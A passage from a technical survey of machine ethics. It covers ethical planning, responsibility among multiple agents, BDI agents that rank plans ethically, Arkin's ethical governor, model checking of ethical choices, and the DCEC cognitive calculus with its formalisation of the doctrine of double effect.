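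Checking a plan against deontology is easy, since the program only has to look up the utility of each action. Checking it against utilitarianism or Asimov's law is PSPACE-complete, as hard as finding out whether a planning task has any solution. The proof for utilitarianism adds two rewards to an arbitrary planning task. The agent can collect the first at any time, but the second only after reaching the task's original goal. A plan that collects only the first reward is permissible if and only if the original goal cannot be reached. A fast way to judge such plans would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any given planning task has a solution.

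*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) shows how fast the number of options grows for an agent that wants the best outcome. Ignoring the order of actions, if the agent may choose at most two of *n* possible actions, the number of plans grows with *n*², reaching 5,051 for 100 actions. If it may choose any number of them, there are 2ⁿ plans, or about 10³⁰ for 100 actions. These are worst-case results, and planners can often exploit the structure of a particular task. A robot could also use a permissible plan without knowing whether it is the best, but strict utilitarianism does not allow that.

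### Explaining a plan

A user who learns only that a plan is "impermissible" does not know how to improve it. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) extract reasons for the verdict from the formula for each principle. Suppose a plan contains a good action and two bad ones. Under deontology, either bad action is enough to make the plan impermissible, so the program can cite just one. If the user wants to repair the plan, the program has to name both, because removing only one would leave the plan impermissible.

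Users can also ask why the plan includes one action rather than another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, take an example from the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot plans to lie to Frank so that he will exercise, and a moderator suggests that it beg him instead. The 2022 system handles such a question in four steps:

1. It adds two requirements to the planning task: the plan must follow the user's suggestion, and it must satisfy a principle the user has chosen.
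2. It runs an ordinary planner on the new task.
3. If there is no solution, it drops the principle and looks for any plan that follows the suggestion.
4. It compares the reasons for the verdicts on the old and new plans.

Under deontology, the original plan in the Frank example is impermissible because lying is bad, while the alternative is permissible because begging is not bad.

The 2022 system uses a simpler definition of harm than the 2019 paper does. A plan causes a bad fact if one of its actions has that fact as an effect and the fact still holds at the end. This is quick to check, but it ignores what would have happened otherwise. Throwing the biggest person off the sinking boat would count as causing a death, even though that person was going to drown anyway.

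Krarup and his co-authors tested whether the explanations help by recruiting 300 people online. They analysed the answers of 245, leaving out those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Each participant read the robot's verdict on the switch case with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. About half saw a contrastive version, which also covered the option of doing nothing. All participants then predicted the robot's verdict on the push case by rating four possible verdicts from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

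Participants who had read the utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would permit pushing than did those who had read either of the other explanations (p < 0.0001 in each comparison). The robot's first verdict cannot fully explain this, since deontology and utilitarianism both permit turning the switch. Contrastive explanations had no significant advantage, and the two most notable differences in their favour had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07.

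The task was fairly easy. The utilitarian explanation, for instance, nearly stated the principle by saying that five saved lives are better than one. No group received a verdict without an explanation, so the study does not measure how much the explanations add to the verdicts. The study also left out double effect, and Krarup and colleagues suspect that when a principle has several conditions, the robot may have to explain the principle itself.

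### Values that cover a whole plan

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, replace numerical utilities with ranked formulas. They write values in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states, so a value can concern any moment of a plan. Its main operators are:

- G*p*: *p* is true from now on.
- F*p*: *p* is true now or at some later time.
- X*p*: *p* is true at the next moment.
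- *p* U *q*: *q* becomes true at some time, and *p* is true until then.

Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds somebody in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. The robot has two values. The more important one is never to do anything dangerous, and the other is never to annoy anyone. It also has two desires, to reach its destination and to get there without delay. Away from the theatre, its two plans compare as follows:

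| Formula | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬dangerous | True | True |
| G ¬annoyed | True | False |
| F destination | True | True |
| F (destination ∧ ¬delayed) | False | True |

The program compares the plans *lexicographically*, starting with the most important rank and moving down only if they tie. Both plans are safe, so they tie on danger. Asking causes less annoyance, so the robot asks, and the program never compares the plans on the robot's desire for speed.

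A setting called the *degree of morality* determines where the desires rank. For an urgent delivery, a designer can place them above the value of not annoying people but below safety. The robot then uses the horn, because this fulfils both desires, whereas asking fulfils only one. Outside the theatre, the robot still asks, since the horn would violate its highest value.

When a rank contains several values, Grandi and his co-authors offer two ways to compare plans. The first counts how many values each plan satisfies. The second ranks one plan above another only if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more, which can leave two plans incomparable. In the trolley cases, if each of the six people's survival is a separate value of equal rank, turning the switch and pushing are each better than doing nothing by the first method, five values to one. The second method cannot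 rank the options in either case, much like HERA's Pareto principle. Neither method distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect.

With ranks, no number of minor values can outweigh a major one, so politeness can never take priority over safety. But each value is either satisfied or violated, so once the robot has annoyed one visitor, annoying the whole ward is no worse unless the designer adds further values. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their language is less suited to values that people satisfy by degrees.

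A program can compare two given plans in polynomial time and can always identify the value or set of values that decided between them. Checking that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether any plan satisfies all the values together. It can therefore be very hard for a robot to determine whether it faces a dilemma.

### Other agents and responsibility

In the hospital example, only the robot acts. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) extends the method to several agents who share the same values. In its example, a childcare robot distributes toys between Adam and Beth. Its values, from most to least important, are that each child ends up with a toy, that nobody takes a toy from anyone else, and that the children have equally many. If there is only one toy, the robot should give it to one of the children, but if equality were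 the most important value, it should keep the toy.

An agent that does not know what the others will do could compare its plans by their best outcomes or by their worst, but both methods can fail. The children could obstruct the robot and grab each other's toys whatever it did, so all its plans have equally bad worst outcomes. Comparing best outcomes doesn't help if several robots share the job of emptying a bin, because for each robot, the best outcome of doing nothing is that another robot empties the bin.

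Grandi and his co-authors suggest that an agent also consider what it might be to blame for. An agent is *passively* responsible for violating a value if, given what everyone else did, it could have prevented the violation. It is *actively* responsible if its own actions made the violation certain. A robot that leaves the bin for others to empty risks being passively responsible if the bin stays full, so it has a reason to empty the bin itself.

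In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) allow agents to be unsure of the starting state as well. They prove that if a value can be satisfied and every agent chooses a plan with no risk of passive responsibility for violating it, the group will satisfy it. This holds even if the agents cannot communicate and none of them could guarantee the result alone.

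Such plans can be very cautious. In their example, a driverless car reaches a junction and does not know whether a second car has already crossed. Each car can move or wait at each of two steps, and they collide if they enter together. Whichever step the car chooses to move at, the other car might move then too, and the first could have avoided the collision by choosing the other step. Its only plan without that risk is to wait at both steps, which makes it actively responsible for never getting across.

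A car that values both safety and progress has to weigh one responsibility against another. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) study agents with several values in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*. Suppose a cleaning robot did nothing when it could have either watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both. If each value is considered separately, the robot is responsible for both failures, just like a robot that could have done both jobs. Parker, Grandi and Lorini therefore hold an agent responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative would have avoided all of them.

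They also let an agent excuse its choice by showing that the alternative would have turned out worse in some circumstances, which is close to Horty's idea of dominance. The strategies that minimise responsibility both with and without excuses are exactly those that minimise regret and that no other strategy dominates. Regret here means how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done given the others' choices.

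### What the designer has to supply

All of these methods take the effects of actions as known. The 2023 work on responsibility allows uncertainty about the starting state and the other agents' plans, but an action's effect is still fixed given the state and everyone's actions. A real robot may drop what it is carrying, which calls for probabilistic planning. Lindner and colleagues also cite as a limitation of HERA that its causal agency models must be built by hand.

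The designer also supplies the utilities, which sometimes determine the verdict. In the 2019 model of the push case, deontology forbids pushing only because the designer gave it a utility of −1. With a utility of 0, deontology would permit the push, although double effect would still forbid it as instrumental harm. HERA can also represent uncertainty about utilities, but it still needs a list of the possibilities.

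The designer also specifies the agent's intentions, in HERA by listing what the agent intends in performing each action. The 2019 paper treats the goal of the planning task as the intention. This is reasonable for a robot, because its planner searches for ways to reach that goal, but it works less well for judging people, whose goals an observer has to infer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead define an agent's intentions in terms of its actions and its beliefs, which they represent as probabilities.

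## Agents that choose by their beliefs, desires and ethical rankings

Programmers write a BDI agent in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, so the agent keeps a record of what it intends. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing.

The programmer also supplies a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (a condition on the agent's beliefs) and a body. A care robot might have this one:

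```
trigger:  new goal "the patient has her medicine"
guard:    the agent believes that the patient is awake
body:     fetch the dose; hand it to the patient
```

The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. It checks its sensors and messages and updates its beliefs.
2. It selects a goal to work on, which may be a new one that its latest beliefs have triggered.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger and guard match, commits to one of them, and adds the steps of that plan to its intentions.
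4. It carries out the next step and returns to the start.

If the patient is asleep, the guard fails and the robot has no plan for delivering the medicine. Explicit ethical reasoning is most useful in situations like this, which the programmer did not provide for.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, added ethics to the third step of the cycle. They created Ethan, a BDI programming language, and used it to write agents that control an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and Dennis and her colleagues assume they are ethical. When no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried them all without success, it requests new plans from a separate route planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent does not send the planner its ranking of these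 concerns, so its ethical policy stays private.

Each concern has a rank that depends on the phase of flight, and a higher number means a graver violation. The agent compares two plans by the gravest concern each would violate. If those tie, it compares the next gravest, and so on.

In one of the test cases, an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The agent has recorded the right turn as tried and will not repeat it. The planner offers three alternatives:

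| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the turn-right rule | 2 |
| Return to base | Hitting an aircraft | 4 |
| Make an emergency landing | Hitting an aircraft, hitting objects on the ground, breaking the 500-foot rule | 4, 3, 2 |

The agent turns left, and the intruder matches the turn again. The two remaining plans tie at rank 4, but the emergency landing also risks a violation of rank 3. The agent therefore returns to base and avoids the collision.

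The ranking depends on whether a plan might violate a concern, but not on how severe or how likely the violation would be. In another case, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left risks hitting the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft. The agent turns left. If it couldn't turn left, it would turn right, no matter how close the person was or how far away the other aircraft was.

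*Formal Raising* uses a similar ranking for actions proposed by any agent or planner, not only a BDI agent. Its program counts the violations at each level of priority, from the highest down. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its ethical model cannot decide between them. A designer can also declare some rules strict, and the program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if another action does not. In the sample settings, non-discrimination is strict, while protecting life has the highest priority but is not strict. The program would therefore choose a non-discriminatory action that let somebody die over a discriminatory one that saved a life.

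### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's module for targeting systems, the *ethical governor*, filters actions instead of ranking them. Arkin describes it in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, as a component bolted on to the end of an existing control system. When the system proposes to fire, the governor grants or denies permission. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain how it does this:

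1. It gathers evidence about the situation and puts it into logical form.
2. It checks the evidence against a list of prohibitions and obligations, and vetoes the action if it would violate any of them.
3. If the action passes, it looks for a weapon, targeting pattern and release position that are likely to neutralise the target with as little collateral damage as possible.

The prohibitions include shooting someone who has surrendered, firing outside a designated zone and damaging a mosque or church. Arkin did not try to encode all the laws of war, and he recommended the governor only for narrow operations, such as clearing a building. His team demonstrated a prototype in simulation but did not intend it for field use.

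The governor reasons in the sense that it compares a description of the scene with explicit constraints. Arkin told Weng that much of the work was based on first-order logic, and that the logic did not have to be deep because the constraints were so explicit. Dennis and Slavkovik object that the governor uses ad hoc techniques and is not grounded in a formal logical theory, so its reasoning process does not guarantee that its deductions are correct. Both descriptions can be true, because a program can store its constraints as logical formulas without using a proof system to draw conclusions from them.

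The laws of war require the harm from an attack to be proportionate to its military purpose, and Nallur argues that no known ethical governor could determine whether an attack meets this requirement. Arkin's governor estimates the damage and checks it against acceptable limits, but a person has to make the most difficult judgement by assigning the target's military necessity.

A veto works well when doing nothing is acceptable, as it usually is when the alternative is killing someone, but less well for an aircraft running out of fuel. In Dennis and colleagues' third case, the agent cannot find a safe landing site, and its planner proposes a field with people in it, a field with overhead power lines and an empty public road. Each option violates some ethical concern, so a governor that treated every concern as a prohibition would veto all three. The Ethan agent chooses the road. It rejects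 the field with people because hitting people ranks as the most serious violation, and the field with power lines because it carries the same risk to infrastructure as the road, plus other risks.

Arkin's group later adapted the governor to provide help for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles, and for their caregivers. The adapted version uses rules from occupational therapy guides and has a robot step in if, for instance, patient and caregiver start yelling at each other. It can therefore initiate an action as well as block one.

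### What the model checker proved

Dennis and her co-authors wanted evidence that could help certify an aircraft, so they used AJPF, a model checker that explores every possible execution of an agent program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes two advantages of AJPF. The tool checks the code that the agent will actually run, and it does so in advance, so it does not slow the agent down.

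For the intruder case, the model checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and her co-authors verified four properties, one for each concern. The property for the gravest concern is, in words:

```
Always: if the agent believes that its chosen plan risks
hitting an aircraft, it believes that every untried plan
violates that concern too.
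```

The other three have the same form, except that the untried plans may violate either the same concern or a graver one, which comes later in the list. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties do not fully test the ranking. If the agent had chosen the emergency landing instead of returning to base after the left turn failed, all four would still have held, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and her co-authors mention that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the best plan.

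*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) extended this work. As Dennis and Slavkovik explain, a component that generated random plans replaced the planner, and the model checker considered every combination of ethical labels. This showed that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

That qualification matters because if the planner fails to notice people in a field and labels it empty, the agent may land on them without violating any verified property. Fisher (2015) made the same point in a talk, saying that verifying a rational agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example of the property that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination. A lost robot with a faulty position sensor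 could satisfy that property.

Including the environment in the model helps only if the model is accurate. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a governor that simulates the likely outcomes of a robot's actions before choosing one. They modelled a robot and a human on a five-by-five grid and used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the robot's chance of rescuing the human from danger. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the calculated probabilities differed greatly from those found in experiments, largely because the modelled environment differed from the experimental one.

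Dennis and Fisher observe that in published case studies, researchers either use very simple methods to gather ethical information or have an oracle supply it. Ethan's planners, for example, were written by hand for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher propose an *ethical arbiter* that receives evidence from several specialised programs, since a simulation can predict a collision but not a threat to somebody's autonomy. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this architecture does not itself solve the problem of gathering evidence.

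Nallur criticises the aircraft work for assuming a single foreseen context and a single applicable plan. The criticism about plans is mistaken, because the agent compares several. The criticism about contexts is closer to the truth. The agent can handle several contexts, but its designer has to know all of them in advance, and the agent can be in only one at a time. If contexts overlapped, their rankings might not combine into one complete ranking. For example, if one context ranked noise below damage to property and another ranked noise below harm to animals, an agent in both could not tell whether damaging property or harming an animal was worse.

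Other researchers have verified ethical decisions without BDI agents. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens moving through a network.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

An agent can have true beliefs and a correct program and still do the wrong thing if its ethical rules are badly chosen. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an example from Juno, a version of the HERA library that AJPF can check. A fire breaks out at night in a smart home, which should turn on the lights and evacuate everybody. A simplified model is:

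```
lights_on      := turn_lights_on
people_can_see := lights_on or daylight
people_leave   := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_safe    := people_leave or no_danger

utilities:  lights_on -1,  people_safe +10
```

The −1 represents the electricity. The home follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. If we remove `lights_on` at night, people cannot see, do not leave and are not safe. The lights are therefore a bad means to a good end, so the home evacuates nobody. As printed, the model also breaks the doctrine's condition against intending anything bad, because it lists the lights being on as an intended consequence.

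Some researchers argue that if the people affected approve an agent's values and priorities, the agent is correct by construction and needs no further verification. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home as a counterexample. Each line of the model looks reasonable, and many people would approve it without noticing what the lines imply together.

Juno's developers could not agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher are now inclined to model electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that having the lights on is no longer bad in itself and the electricity use is a side effect. But a similar change to the HERA model of the push case made the doctrine permit the push. It is hard to see a rule that would allow the first change and rule out the second without relying on the verdicts people already want.

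Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that a developer can check. One kind concerns whether the program follows its ethical theory. For example, they verified a robot that used Asimov's laws to choose between tasks. They used a model checker to try every way two or three tasks could compare under each law. This confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law, which tells robots to protect themselves, only when every alternative violated the first or second.

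The other kind of check tests whether the theory and its rankings give the right answer in a particular scenario. For example, the smart home should always evacuate in a fire, by day or by night, and an aircraft should land on a public road only if no empty field is available. These checks can expose a bad rule, but someone has to know the right answer first, which is easy for a house fire and much harder for a trolley case. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent that learns its users' values could repeat these checks as it learns and flag preferences that conflict with standard ethics.

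### Judging other agents

Ethan agents compare their own plans, but they have no means of judging what another agent has done. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a method for doing both. It has four processes:

1. *Awareness* produces the agent's beliefs and desires from the state of the world.
2. *Evaluation* finds out which actions are possible and which are desirable.
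3. *Goodness* uses values and moral rules to find out which actions are moral.
4. *Rightness* applies a ranked list of ethical principles to these results and selects an action.

A value such as generosity comes with a description of the acts that support it, for instance giving money to a poor person. A moral rule classifies acts or values as good or bad in certain situations.

Cointe and his co-authors tested the method with an ASP program about Robin Hood. Robin wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich. One of his moral rules is that generosity to the poor is good, and Paul is the only poor person he knows of. His highest principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. No action satisfies it, because he has no desire to give money to Paul. His second principle gives more weight to morality, and only giving to Paul satisfies it, so he gives to Paul. His third principle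 gives more weight to his desires, and either courting Marian or robbing Prince John would satisfy it. If Robin ranked it second, he would do one of those instead.

The same program can judge somebody else. Suppose Little John gives money to Peter. Robin can judge this in three ways:

- In a *blind* judgement, he uses only his own beliefs and ethics. Robin does not believe that Peter is poor, so he judges the gift unethical.
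- In a *partially informed* judgement, he replaces some of his own information with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and with these beliefs Robin judges the gift ethical.
- In a *fully informed* judgement, he uses all of Little John's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, and checks whether Little John has followed his own ethics.

Comparing the first two judgements is useful because it shows that Robin and Little John disagree about who is poor, not about what is right. But the blind judgement is too strict. The program classifies an action as ethical only if Robin would have selected it himself, so anybody who waits counts as unethical. A fully informed judgement can be too lenient, because a thief would pass if robbing the poor were right by his own principles. Cointe and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not measure how far an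 action falls short of being right.

### From judgements to trust

In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent uses its judgements of another agent to build an image of how ethically that agent behaves. It derives a level of trust from this image and uses that trust to decide whether to cooperate. The demonstration uses agents that manage financial assets. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier also describe BDI agents that trade according to the ethical preferences of the people they represent.

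Cointe (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique*, gives a formula for the image an agent forms of another agent's compliance with a moral rule:

```
image = total weight of the actions that comply
        ---------------------------------------
        total weight of all the actions judged
```

Suppose a trader makes four small purchases that comply with a rule against investing in tobacco, and one large purchase that breaks it. If all five have the same weight, the image is 4/5, or 0.8. If the large purchase has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 1, the image is 4/8, or 0.5. The program converts this number into a grade, which the agent can use to form a belief about whether to trust the trader. Both the moral rule and the choice of weights can therefore affect whether the agent trusts the trader.

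Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, describe several difficulties with judging agents by their behaviour. In their example, Little John thinks it immoral to steal from the poor, while Friar Tuck thinks it immoral to steal from anyone. Friar Tuck never steals, so he always complies with Little John's rule, but Little John breaks Friar Tuck's rule whenever he robs the rich. If trust were based on compliance, Little John might therefore trust Friar Tuck without being trusted in return. Little John also cannot tell from Friar Tuck's compliance alone that Friar Tuck's rule is more general than his own.

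Judging can itself be unethical, for example if an agent condemns another after too few observations. The timing of a judgment also matters. When Little John robs a rich man, he briefly becomes rich himself, and Robin's rules might then allow robbing him. Boissier and his co-authors argue that Robin should not immediately treat Little John as rich, because Little John's ethics will lead him to give the money away. To judge him fairly, Robin needs a belief about what Little John intends to do next.

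## How cognitive calculi represent and prove ethical claims

To judge Little John fairly, Robin needs a belief about an intention. A cognitive calculus can express this in a single formula:

```
B(robin, t, I(john, t, happens(action(john, give), t')))
```

A formula can express that, at time *t*, Robin believes that Little John intends to give the money away at time *t′*. The operators for belief, intention and knowledge can be nested to any depth, so another formula could express that Little John knows what Robin believes about him.

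Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have built a family of these calculi. Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the family in 2008 with a calculus that had no operators for obligation. They used it to model the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

### From a logic to a cognitive calculus

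A logic usually has a formal language, a set of inference rules and a semantics, which specifies when formulas are true. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, turn a logic into a cognitive calculus in three steps:

1. Add operators to the language for mental states and acts, such as knowing, believing, perceiving and communicating. Also add a way to state that one formula is provable from others.
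2. Remove the semantics.
3. Add inference rules for the new operators, for example "if *a* knows that *p*, infer that *a* believes that *p*".

Most logics of belief use possible worlds, and count someone as believing *p* if *p* is true in every world compatible with their beliefs. In a cognitive calculus, the inference rules alone fix what "believes" means instead. The word "and" can be explained in the same way, by the rules that "*p* and *q*" follows from *p* together with *q*, and that *p* and *q* each follow from "*p* and *q*".

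Logicians normally check inference rules against a semantics, to show that the rules yield all the valid formulas and no others. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a cognitive calculus is sound or complete, because it has no account of truth apart from its rules. They mention a semantics based on hypergraphs that could provide one, but do not develop it. Without a developed semantics, anyone who doubts a rule has to judge it by the conclusions it produces.

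### The operators and rules of DCEC

The deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC, is the cognitive calculus that researchers have used most for ethics. It contains the event calculus and the quantifiers "every" and "some", and adds these operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* perceives at *t* that φ |
| K(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows at *t* that φ |
| B(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* believes at *t* that φ |
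| D(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* desires at *t* that φ |
| I(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends at *t* that φ |
| S(*a*, *b*, *t*, φ) | *a* tells *b* at *t* that φ |
| C(*t*, φ) | it is common knowledge at *t* that φ |
| O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ) | if φ holds, *a* ought at *t* to bring about χ |

Here P means "perceives", not "is permissible" as in standard deontic logic. A prohibition is an O formula whose last argument is negated.

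Four of the rules are:

```
1. from  K(a, t, φ)
   infer φ

2. from  S(s, h, t, φ)
   infer B(h, t, B(s, t, φ))

3. from  B(a, t1, Γ),  Γ ⊢ φ,  t1 ≤ t2
   infer B(a, t2, φ)

4. from  B(a, t, φ)
   and   B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ))
   and   O(a, t, φ, χ)
   infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ))
```

By rule 1, whatever somebody knows is true. By rule 2, a hearer believes that the speaker believes what the speaker says, so nobody suspects a lie. In rule 3, Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from the set of formulas Γ. Under this rule, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and go on believing it. People are not like this, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord intend the rule as an idealisation that fits organisations and other deliberate actors better.

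Rule 4 turns obligations into intentions. Suppose a care robot believes that a dose is due and that it ought to deliver any dose that is due. If it really has that duty, then by rule 4 it knows that it intends to deliver the dose, and by rule 1 it does intend to. The premise that the robot really has the duty is odd, because it makes an intention depend on something outside the robot's mind. If two robots have the same beliefs but only one really has the duty, the rule gives an intention only to that one. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) uses a simplified calculus without that premise, in which believing that one has an obligation is enough to produce a goal.

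Another rule infers from an agent's intention to act that it perceives the action happening. Perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true, so an agent in DCEC always does any duty it recognises. In *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) acknowledge that this ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions. Their version of the rule also covers any intended state of affairs, so an agent who intended that nobody die could infer that nobody would. The 2017 version avoids this by applying only to actions.

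### The killer and the owner of the knife

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a short proof that "knows" cannot be treated as an ordinary predicate of first-order logic, like "is taller than", without special operators. In their example, a detective, *a*, knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns it, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer.

```
1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))     premise
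2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe))             premise
3. Moe = owner(knife)             premise
4. K(a, Killer(Moe))              from 1 and 3
5. contradiction                  from 2 and 4
```

The three premises could all be true together. The mistake is in line 4, where first-order logic allows one name for a person to be replaced with another inside "the detective knows that...". The simplified hospital example of 2006 would allow the same swap because its deontic operators are ordinary first-order functions, but it contains no equations that could lead to this kind of mistake. In DCEC, the detective can conclude that Moe is the killer only if she also knows line 3.

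### How ShadowProver searches for proofs

A theorem prover for DCEC has to block this swap without becoming too slow. Treating the operators as ordinary predicates is fast but allows the proof above. A programmer can also describe all the rules of the calculus within first-order logic and have a prover reason about them. This is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "excruciatingly slow". Their own program, ShadowProver, hides the modal formulas (those that begin with an operator such as K or B) from a first-order prover. Govindarajulu and colleagues sketch the method, which they call shadowing:

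1. Replace each modal formula with a new letter that has no internal structure.
2. Ask a first-order prover, SNARK, whether the goal follows.
3. If it does not, go back to the original formulas, apply the rules for the operators, and work out what follows inside each agent's beliefs.
4. Add the results and start again. If there is nothing new to add, report failure.

In the knife example, step 1 gives:

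```
K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))     becomes    p
¬K(a, Killer(Moe))             becomes    ¬q
Moe = owner(knife)             stays as it is
```

SNARK still sees the equation, but *p* contains no names to swap, so it cannot derive *q* and there is no contradiction.

One of their examples shows why the loop is necessary. John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes the conjunction of the two. After shadowing, the premises are *p* and *q* and the goal is a third letter, *r*, so SNARK fails. ShadowProver then reasons inside John's beliefs, where "happy and smiling" follows from the two separate statements. It adds a formula stating that he believes this conjunction. That formula becomes *r* in the next round, so SNARK succeeds at once.

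Govindarajulu and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the algorithm is sound and complete relative to the rules, meaning that it finds all the proofs the rules allow and no others. Soundness and completeness in this sense can be defined even for a calculus without a semantics. But because DCEC contains first-order logic, no program can determine for every formula whether it is provable, and some searches will never end.

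### Double effect, clause by clause

The 2017 formalisation tests whether an agent *a* may perform an action α at time *t* in a situation σ, given background knowledge Γ and a time horizon H. A function μ gives every fluent a utility at each moment. An effect is good if the action starts a fluent with positive utility or ends one with negative utility, and bad if it does the reverse. In simplified notation, with *g* for any good effect and *b* for any bad one, the action must pass five clauses:

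| Clause | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Γ ⊬ O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬α) | The action is not forbidden |
| F2 | Γ ⊢ net utility up to H > γ | It does enough good on balance |
| F3a | Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, *g*), for some *g* | The agent intends a good effect |
| F3b | Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, *b*), for every *b* | The agent intends no bad effect |
| F4 | Γ ⊢ ¬(*b* ▷ *g*), for every *b* and *g* | No bad effect is a means to a good one |

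The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove", and ▷ is an operator for "is a means to".

The table gives F1 in a corrected form. The published formula has an extra negation:

```
Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))
```

Read literally, this requires that nobody can prove the action *not* forbidden, so an action that the ethical code explicitly permits would fail and one that a consistent code forbids would pass. The accompanying text, however, says that the action is "not forbidden". *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) lists the inner formula with and without its negation under "Forbiddenness/Permissibility", which confirms that O(...¬...) expresses a prohibition and ¬O(...¬...) a permission.

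There are two ways to repair the clause. Deleting the extra negation gives the version in the table, which permits an action unless the agent can prove it forbidden. Changing ⊬ to ⊢ gives a stricter version that requires a proof of permission, as Bringsjord and his co-authors required in 2006. The two versions differ on any action the code does not mention. The lenient version is probably intended, because F3b uses the same pattern for "does not intend".

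Both F1 and F3b require that something be unprovable, which no program can confirm in every case. An agent passes F3b by default if the background knowledge contains no information about its malicious intentions.

F2 adds up utilities over time:

```
sum over y from t+1 to H of
    [ total μ(f, y) of the fluents f that α starts
    − total μ(f, y) of the fluents f that α ends ]   >   γ
```

For F3a, the text also requires that F2 still hold when the intended effect is the only good effect counted, but the formula leaves this condition out. The condition prevents an agent from using unintended benefits to justify a serious harm done for a trivial aim.

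### The "means" operator

To find out whether a harm is a means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete everything involved in the harm from the description and check whether the good effect still occurs. They use two auxiliary operations:

- ⊙(*f*) collects everything that a fluent *f* names. For "Jack is married to Mary's sister", it gives Jack, Mary's sister and Mary.
- ⊗(Γ, θ) keeps only the formulas in Γ that do not mention anything in the set θ.

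The published definition contains another slip. For a fluent *f* that holds before a fluent *g*, the central condition should be the second of these lines, but the paper prints the first:

```
printed:     Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f))  ⊢  ¬Holds(g, t2)
intended:        ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f))  ⊢  ¬Holds(g, t2)
```

According to the text, *f* is a means to *g* if *g* changes when we remove the formulas that mention the things in *f*. The operator ⊗ already removes those formulas, so subtracting its result from Γ leaves only the formulas that should have been removed.

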